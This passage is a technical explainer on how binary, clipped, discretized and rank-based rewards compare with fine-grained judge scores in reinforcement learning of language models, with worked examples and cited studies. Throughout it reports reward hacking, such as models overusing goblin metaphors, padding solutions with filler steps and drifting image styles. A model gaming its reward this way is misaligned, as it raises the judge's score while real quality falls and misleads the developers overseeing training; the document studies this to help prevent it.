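# Binary, clipped and discretized rewards versus fine-grained judge scores in language model training

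## How a judge's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning comes after a large language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes responses to prompts. A second system, the *judge*, scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution over responses, given a prompt.

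Judges differ in how fine their scores are. Developers train a *reward model* on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and it usually outputs one unbounded real number per response. A general language model can also act as a judge when prompted to grade responses. A *verifier* returns only pass or fail, usually after checking the final answer to a maths problem against a reference answer.

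A policy trained on fine-grained scores can learn to raise the score without giving better answers. One proposed remedy is to make the score coarser by capping it, squashing it into a fixed range, sorting it into a few grades or reducing it to pass/fail. Researchers disagree about how much this helps and what its drawbacks are, and most of the disagreement is about how the training algorithm uses the score.

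### One training step

In an invented example, a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. The policy writes five responses, A to E, and a reward model scores them 8.0, 5.5, 4.5, 1.0 and −2.0. Only the gaps between these scores matter. In standard reward model training, a gap of $d$ between two responses corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ that people would prefer the higher-scoring one, so the 2.5-point gap between A and B means the model predicts that 92% of people would pick A.

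Training aims to raise the average score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $x$ for a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all such prompts and responses. No computer can run through every possible response, so the algorithm has to work out from a handful of samples which way to move $\theta$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the usual solution. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns an impossible sum into an average over the policy's own samples. With one further term, the baseline $b(x)$,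 the result is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. It is multiplied by the *advantage*, which is the score minus the baseline. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger update.

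If the judge added 100 to every score, the responses would be the same, but without subtracting a baseline, the algorithm would try to sharply raise the probability of all five, including the worst. These increases would cancel out only over very many samples. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes much of this noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

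Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind much early work on human feedback, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

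$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. This is *group normalization*. In the reported run the group held 64 responses per question, and every token of a response received the same advantage. The division puts all prompts on one scale, and it also magnifies small differences whenever the scores in a group lie close together.

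The five explanations of the blue sky have a mean score of 3.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.51, which gives advantages of 1.31, 0.60, 0.31, −0.68 and −1.54. A gets more than four times the weight of C, although both are above average. A coarser reward, such as pass/fail, goes into the same formula without any change to the algorithm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula with $r_i = 1$ if a verifier finds the response equivalent to the reference answer and $r_i = 0$ otherwise.

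(PPO and GRPO also contain a step that goes by the name of clipping. It limits how far an update can shift the policy's probabilities and leaves the judge's scores alone, so it is a different thing from clipping a reward.)

Most versions of this training add a brake. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the full objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

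The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this *KL penalty*; in *DeepSeekMath* it was 0.04. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not correct a judge that scores the wrong response higher. Lambert notes that many recent projects on mathematical and other reasoning tasks, where a verifier supplies the reward, omit the penalty.

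### Reward hacking

The number $r(x,y)$ is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true quality* developers want, such as the explanation being correct and easy enough for a ten-year-old to follow. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises during training while true quality stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

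A judge can look sound before training and still fail in this way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some starting policy. Optimization can then break the correlation, since later responses may no longer resemble those on which the judge was reliable. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward also gets better at the measured task on new prompts, but that task is not quite the intended one.

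A mild example comes from OpenAI, whose models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The source was a reward signal for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality. Developers meant it to reward good answers, but it also gave higher scores to creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. The case illustrates the general mechanism, in which training reinforces a small difference in score that is unrelated to the quality of the answer.

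### Four ways to coarsen a score

*Clipping* replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. A cap clips only at the top. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried capping the score $r$ with $\min(r, 5.0)$, and clipping it to within one standard deviation of a running mean.

A *bounded transform* is a smooth increasing function that maps scores into a fixed range. Fu and colleagues favour $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r$ is the judge's score for the new response and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its score for a response from the reference model. Under the rule given earlier for reading score gaps, the transformed score is the judge's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new response to the reference one.

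*Discretization* sorts scores into a few grades and treats all responses in a grade as equal. With two grades it is *binarization*, or pass/fail.

Applied to the five explanations, they give the following rewards, with the GRPO advantage in brackets:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.0 (1.31) | 5.5 (0.60) | 4.5 (0.31) | 1.0 (−0.68) | −2.0 (−1.54) |
| Cap at 5 | 5.0 (0.83) | 5.0 (0.83) | 4.5 (0.65) | 1.0 (−0.61) | −2.0 (−1.69) |
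| Sigmoid centred on 3 | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.84) | 0.82 (0.58) | 0.12 (−1.08) | 0.01 (−1.34) |
| Three grades, cuts at 0 and 4 | 2 (0.75) | 2 (0.75) | 2 (0.75) | 1 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.75) |
| Pass/fail, cut at 4 | 1 (0.82) | 1 (0.82) | 1 (0.82) | 0 (−1.22) | 0 (−1.22) |

The cap gives A and B the same reward and leaves scores under 5 unchanged. The sigmoid keeps all five in order but shrinks the gap between A and B from 2.5 points to 0.07, while C and D stay far apart. Three grades give A, B and C the same reward. Pass/fail does too, and it also gives D and E the same reward.

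Discretization removes differences within a grade and enlarges those that straddle a boundary, although the five scores happen not to show the second effect. With a cut at 4, a response scored 4.1 passes and one scored 3.9 fails, even though their raw scores are almost tied. The placement of the boundary therefore matters a great deal.

Linearly rescaling scores to a fixed range, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, does not coarsen them. Group normalization undoes the change and produces the same advantages as the original scores.

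### Where the coarsening happens

A developer can make the reward coarse by limiting the verdicts a judge can give. Verifiers are inherently limited this way, and a prompt can impose the same limit on a language model. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two chatbot answers that requires the judge to end with one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. There is no finer score, and the judging model determines how much better one answer must be to win rather than tie.

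Alternatively, the judge can return its usual fine-grained score, which a separate function coarsens before training. Every row of the table uses this method. Because the raw scores are saved, the developer can choose the cutoff, change it later, and track the raw score during training.

The number of values a reward can take also depends on how several verdicts are combined. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each usually judged met or not met and given a weight. Lambert reprints a prompt for writing rubrics that specifies 7 to 20 items for a science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Although each item is pass/fail, adding up ten equally weighted items can give eleven different totals, and unequal weights can give more. A developer who wants a binary final reward has to combine the items in some other way, for instance by passing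 only the responses that meet all ten.

### What is in dispute

If A, B and C explain the blue sky equally well and A got its extra points for being longer, the raw advantages train the policy to write longer answers, and the three-grade reward does not. If A is instead the clearest of the three, the raw advantages teach the policy something useful that the three-grade reward discards. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. The value of coarsening depends on whether it removes the small score differences that a policy can learn to exploit, and on how much useful signal it removes with them.

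Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for coarser rewards in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They say that most prompts have many equally good answers, but a judge with continuous scores will nearly always rank some above others. They call this *oversensitivity* and consider it worse than random noise because a policy can learn whatever pattern lies behind it. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers to a question asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, but a leading reward model scored them −1.3 and −19.3. Lambert similarly suggests, without experimental support, that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function when the function is a smooth surface.

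Coarsening the scores can hide a spurious difference between two responses, but it cannot correct their order when the judge has scored the worse one higher. In the same Wimbledon example, Jack Sock, who did not win that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah, so any threshold low enough to pass Farah also passes Sock.

Viswanathan and colleagues concede that a continuous score can reward partial progress and distinguish a great answer from a good one. With a pass/fail reward and group normalization, if all five responses to a prompt fail, each score equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Earlier researchers had proposed for related reasons that a good judge needs high variance in its scores. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps between responses of different quality but harms between responses of equal quality. That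 seems right, but it requires the developer to know which responses are equal, which is what the judge was meant to determine.

A more worrying objection is that coarse scores may create new opportunities for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to compression, the loss of information when a judge reduces many aspects of quality to one simple score. It counts binary checking of outcomes among the causes. For example, if a valid proof and a fabricated argument receive the same reward, training does not favor the proof, and the fabrication may be easier to produce. Coarser scores reduce the effect of spurious differences in quality, but they can also hide more of the real ones.

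There is also no theoretical guarantee that a coarser score is safe. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They found that ignoring fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes usually does not make a proxy unhackable. Across all possible randomized policies, a proxy and a true reward can meet the condition only if one of them is constant. This standard is demanding because a single bad policy in that huge set violates it, while a training run reaches only a few of those policies. A pass/fail reward may therefore still reduce hacking a good deal in practice. But its average is the probability of a pass, which can rise gradually during training like the average of any other score.

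## How small score differences get optimized

A policy can learn from a very small score difference if it keeps recurring, but it learns almost nothing from large random differences because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.01 points to responses that open by complimenting the question, and the gap between its scores for two equally good responses varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. The compliment hardly matters in a single comparison. Over $n$ comparisons, however, its bonus adds up to $0.01n$, while the random part grows only to about $0.3\sqrt{n}$. After 100 comparisons, the bonus totals 1 and the random part is typically about 3. The two are equal at 900 comparisons, and after 90,000 the bonus totals 900 while the random part is about 90.

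Training runs can be long enough for this to happen. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on writing, instruction following and decision support, with 512 responses per step for about 800 steps, or roughly 410,000 scored responses per run. When they rescored the same responses to 100 prompts ten times, a response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time with language models as the only judges, and 11.8% when programs also checked requirements such as length. Despite this noise, training on the combined score raised the average benchmark result of all four policies they tried.

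The recurring part gives the average score a slope. If a share $p$ of responses contain the compliment, the average score is $0.01p$ higher than it would otherwise be, so any increase in $p$ raises it. Purely random errors add nothing to the slope, because no change in the policy makes lucky scores more common. If a single parameter $z$ controls the share through $p = \sigma(z)$, the gradient is

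$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.01\,p(1-p)$$

This stays positive as long as some responses have the compliment and some do not. Halving the bonus doubles the training time, but $p$ still rises towards 1.

A KL penalty creates a stopping point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result for where training with the penalty ends up:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

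A gap of 0.01 therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{0.01/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is 1.28, and a compliment that appeared in 10% of responses before training would appear in 12.5% afterward. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is about 22,000, and nearly every response would contain the compliment.

Scoring errors that look random cancel out only if they have no pattern that a policy could reproduce from one prompt to the next. A trained reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are a fixed function of the response. Viswanathan and colleagues expect reward hacking when that function is easier to learn than true quality.

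OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which is an example of a recurring reward preference affecting a deployed model. To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that lacked them. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so a preference does not have to hold everywhere to shape a policy. The habit also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded, as mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. It describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but gives no score sizes, so the case supports the claim that a recurring preference can shape a policy, but not that a tiny one would have been enough.

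### Division by the standard deviation

Group normalization discards the absolute size of score differences. Suppose one group of four responses has scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and another has scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The first group has a mean of 0.815 and a standard deviation of about 0.011, and the second has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.335. The gaps between scores are thirty times as wide in the second group, but both groups get the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34), so training optimizes the small differences as strongly as the large ones.

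Dividing by the spread of scores within a group does not change which responses in that group training favours, or in what proportion. If every prompt had the same spread, the division would amount to changing the learning rate. The problem arises because the spread differs between prompts. When responses to a prompt differ a lot in quality, most of the spread probably reflects quality. When they are about equally good, the remaining spread comes mostly from the judge's quirks, and the division gives those quirks the same weight in training as real differences in quality on other prompts.

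It also weakens the KL penalty where scores are close. For a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_r$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\sigma_r} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

so the balance between score and penalty is the one that a coefficient of $\beta\sigma_r$ would give with the raw scores. For the near-tied group, a nominal coefficient of 0.04 acts like one of about 0.0004.

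Random errors grow in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's update has a lower bound, which rises as the variance of the prompt's rewards falls. This noise makes learning slower and less stable. It can still cancel out over many prompts, unlike a recurring bias.

Rounding to one decimal place before normalization makes all four scores in the first group 0.8, so their advantages become zero. The second group's advantages stay the same. But the result depends on where the scores fall. Scores of 0.83, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.87 round to 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which normalize to −1, −1, 1 and 1, so a near-tie again receives full-sized advantages.

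Pass/fail rewards limit the problem because their standard deviation, unless it is zero, cannot be arbitrarily small. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 when one response passes or one fails, and 0.5 when half pass. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) finds that dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale of pass/fail rewards by a factor of at most 1.51. The paper studies recommendation, where the policy writes lists of items and a fractional reward can measure the share of people who named an item. If 40 people answered and only one list in a group contains an item that one of them named, that list can get the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but a run on a different model with a control on length trained normally. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

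### Pref-GRPO and the "illusory advantage"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for reward hacking in image generation. There the policy turns a text prompt into an image, and GRPO computes advantages by the same formula as for text. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, and compared several reward models. With HPSv2, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 as the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually shifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

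Automatic tests detected only some of the damage. Training with HPSv2 lowered the score on UniGenBench, a benchmark from the same paper that measures how well images match their prompts, from 61.30 to 58.77, but three image-quality models that were not used in training rated the resulting images slightly higher than the original model's. Training with UnifiedReward raised the UniGenBench score to 63.62 despite the darkening.

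The proposed explanation starts from the fact that reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. Group normalization turns these negligible gaps into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call an *illusory advantage*. In simplified form, with $\Delta r_i$ for the score of image $i$ minus the group mean, their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big]$$

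They conclude that gradient size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$. That would be true only if the $\Delta r_i$ stayed fixed, but they shrink along with $\sigma_r$. The average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal, so a near-tie produces an update of ordinary size, even though such small score differences justify a much smaller one. HPSv2 had the more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner, which is consistent with the explanation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two reward models, which also differ in other ways.

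Their remedy replaces each image's score with its *win rate*, the share of the other images in the group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if image $i$ wins the comparison and 0 otherwise. UnifiedReward-Think, a judge built for pairwise comparison, picks a winner in each of the 28 possible pairs of eight images, and GRPO then normalizes the win rates like any other reward. In a timing test, pairwise judging raised reward computation time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. The resulting model scored 69.46 on UniGenBench, led on all four measures of image quality, and did not drift into dark or oversaturated images.

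The switch to a pairwise judge also changed the form of the reward, so Wang and colleagues ran another version that kept UnifiedReward and converted its scores into win rates. They report that this alone substantially reduced the darkening, and they conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor. Most of the benchmark improvement, however, came with the new judge. Converting the scores raised the UniGenBench result from 63.62 to 64.32, a gain of 0.70 points, while switching to the pairwise judge raised it to 69.46, a gain of 5.84.

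### What ranking does to near-ties

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out over the whole range from 0 to 1, giving a larger standard deviation. That cannot be the full explanation. Ranking four responses with no ties always gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however close the scores were, and normalization then removes the extra spread. The following advantages come from applying each treatment before group normalization:

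| Scores | No treatment | Rounded to one decimal | Converted to win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.97 | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, 1.72 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

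Converting evenly spaced scores to win rates doesn't change the advantages. In the group with an outlier, the conversion makes the treatment of near-ties worse. The three lowest responses score within 0.02 of one another, but ranking spreads their advantages from −1.34 to 0.45, so the algorithm reinforces the highest of the three. With only two responses per prompt, the conversion never changes the advantages, because normalization keeps only the sign of the score gap, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

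Ranking reduces the advantage a response can get from an extreme score. In a group of eight, a single outlier can reach an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary normalization, but under ranking the top response gets 1.53 however far ahead it is, so an image that already beats the others gains nothing from being more saturated. This may be why converting UnifiedReward's scores reduced the darkening. Ranking does not remove the bias, because a reward model that always scores the darker of two equally good images 0.001 higher will still rank the darkest one first.

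A separate pairwise judge could avoid this if its verdicts on near-ties were almost random, since equally good images would then have similar win rates on average. Such random errors do little harm. When Wang and colleagues reversed each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. An image with a true win rate of $w$ has an expected win rate of $0.1 + 0.8w$ after the reversals, so every gap shrinks by the same proportion and the order is preserved. The experiment did not test a judge that consistently errs in the same direction.

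Win rates also make reward hacking harder to spot from the training curve. Each win for one image is a loss for another, so without ties the average win rate in each group stays at 0.5 throughout training. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean strengthens a reward with a constant total across the group by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ for groups of size $K$, or 1.14 for groups of eight. They consider this harmless when the win rate is the only reward.

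### Training without the division

A more direct remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the change to the training objective that separates Dr. GRPO from GRPO. The group scored 0.80 to 0.83 then has one-thirtieth as much influence on the update as the group scored 0.1 to 1.0. Training still reinforces a recurring 0.01 preference, but real differences in quality can outweigh it.

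Weng and colleagues compared the two methods on a fine-grained reward between 0 and 1 that combined a rubric, an overall grade and program checks. They reasoned that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect a much larger quality gap than scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although normalization gives both groups the same advantages. Their alternative multiplied the mean-centred scores by a fixed factor of 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. With all other training settings the same, the two runs began alike, but the one without division then improved faster and peaked higher on both the training reward and IFEval, a test of instruction following.

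They present this as a diagnostic and use a different judge from the one in their main experiments. It also tests learning speed more than reward hacking. A hacked policy would also show a higher training reward, and IFEval checks explicit instructions, so it could miss a drift in style. The fixed factor is another complication because it enlarges updates for groups with a standard deviation above one-sixth and shrinks them for the rest.

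*AlphaBet* (2026) provides clearer evidence that the division can harm training when the size of the score matters. It trained forecasting agents with rewards for the accuracy of their stated probabilities. In controlled runs, dividing by the standard deviation steadily worsened those probabilities, mostly by making them too extreme, while the agents' top choice was right about as often as without it. The division seems to matter much less with pass/fail rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, and its final accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO.

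Dropping the division can also make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Without the division, the correctness reward ended higher than under standard GRPO, but average test accuracy was slightly lower, and 0% of test responses were in the correct format, compared with 76.33% under standard GRPO. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training. Its method, which normalizes each reward separately before combining them, reached 80.66% correct format and the highest accuracy of the three.

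## Capping rewards

Once a response reaches a cap $c$, it gains nothing by scoring higher. Below the limit the slope is unchanged, and a compliment worth 0.01 points raises the reward of a response scored 3.0 by as much as before. Most policies produce responses on both sides of the limit. If a change in style adds a small amount $\delta$ to every score, the average reward rises by

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r+\delta,\,c)] - \mathbb{E}[\min(r,\,c)] \;\approx\; \delta \cdot P(r < c)$$

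If 30% of responses score below the cap, a bonus of 0.01 raises the average reward by 0.003. The incentive shrinks as more responses reach the cap and disappears once they all do.

Group normalization can undo the fading of the training signal near the cap. Suppose seven of eight responses reach a cap of 5 and the eighth scores 4.99. The cap removes any differences among the seven, so each gets an advantage of 0.38, while the eighth gets −2.65. These advantages would be the same if the eighth had scored −10.

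### Clipping in Atari agents

Clipping became standard in DeepMind's game-playing agents as a way to handle games whose scores differ greatly in scale, not to prevent reward hacking. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained the same network design on seven Atari games, counting every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. Atari scores are whole numbers, so this is the same as clipping each change in score to the range from −1 to 1, the rule usually associated with DQN, the better-known 2015 version of the agent. Clipping limited the size of the errors the network learned from, so one learning rate could work for every game. A drawback noted in the paper is that the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

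Clipping changes which behaviour is best, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, many times as much as a pellet, but both count as 1 after clipping. The agent therefore maximizes how often it scores instead of how many points it collects. The researchers could not simply remove the clipping, because typical gradient sizes then differed between games by a factor of more than a million. Their alternative, Pop-Art, normalizes the network's prediction targets using their running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network's last layer to keep its existing predictions unchanged.

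In a comparison on 57 games, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher than the agent trained with clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents considering only the next dozen or so seconds. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games, with a median advantage of only 0.4%. Clipping changed the objective in almost every game, but its effect on performance varied from game to game.

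According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compressing the predicted values with a squashing function became the dominant method in later Atari agents. With this method, a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is still worth more than a pellet.

The researchers wanted to maximize game points, so clipping discarded real differences. A judge's score is only a proxy, and the part discarded may be misleading. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "reward capping" among possible remedies for reward hacking. They thought it could prevent strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but could not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes if it was rewarded for seeing no mess. That robot gets the same reward as one that has cleaned the room, so any cap low enough to affect the cheat affects honest work equally. They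 added that designers might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each timestep.

### Clip and Delta

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on maths problems with PPO. They used a *process reward model*, a judge that scores each step of a solution. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus a bonus for a correct final answer. Each step score was at most 1, but nothing limited the number of steps, so the total reward had no cap.

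One policy, asked for the tenth term of a sequence, began with five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then kept adding steps that consisted of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". Each of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the total for the solution reached 146.42. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so 39 filler steps at 0.13 each would have earned more.

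The first fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $s_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a poor one costs something, so no number of steps can push the total above zero.

The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

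The final step gets zero because the bonus for a correct answer already covers it. When the rewards are summed, every score except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is $s_1$. The rewards from any later step $k$ onward likewise sum to $s_k$. Training therefore still favours a good step over a poor one at the same point in the solution, but later steps cannot add to a step's credit.

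A shortened version of the example, with five sensible steps (0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93) and three filler steps (0.20, 0.12 and 0.13), gives these totals before any bonus for the answer:

| | Sensible steps only | With three filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw step scores | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Clip with $\eta = 0.9$ | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Filler pays under the raw sum, costs something under Clip and makes no difference under Delta.

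Adding raw step scores to the reward left the model less accurate than it was before training. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved 24.90% of problems before training and 30.58% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. With raw step scores added, it solved 11.16% after one pass through the data and got worse from there. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five. Accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta, and 31.44% with both.

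Clip and Delta thus repaired the damage, but the process reward model then helped only slightly. Across six models, the combination changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with training on correct answers alone. The gains were more consistent, at 0.41 to 1.84 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token.

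Later researchers have limited the total in other ways. *rePIRL* (2026) averages the step scores when training its process reward model. An average cannot grow without limit, but repeating a high-scoring sentence can still raise it, and Gao, Xu and colleagues had found that a length-normalized reward could favour solutions that repeated their last sentence many times. *Stop Summation* (2025) bases credit on the lowest step score, which an extra step can reduce but never increase. In its experiments, training on summed scores also led to a subtler hack than filler, in which the policy produced more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution.

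Other methods rely more on the final answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties step rewards to the outcome, after finding that two other step-level judges gave rising rewards to repetitive text while accuracy fell. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, reduces the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. With a fixed weight, the agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Agents trained with the fading weight averaged a score of 0.568, close to the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

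*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead deducts 0.3 for circular reasoning that never reaches the right answer and 0.5 for a missing answer box, with a minimum total of zero. A floor has the opposite drawback to a cap. A circular solution with 0.2 points of partial credit already scores zero, so omitting the answer box doesn't lower its score further.

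### Heavy-tailed errors

The best theoretical argument for a bound concerns rare, enormous scoring errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the judge's error. They ask whether a KL penalty is enough to keep training on $U$ from going wrong. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

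$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative odds within each side of the threshold alone. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average reward, since a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. The KL divergence is approximately

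$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

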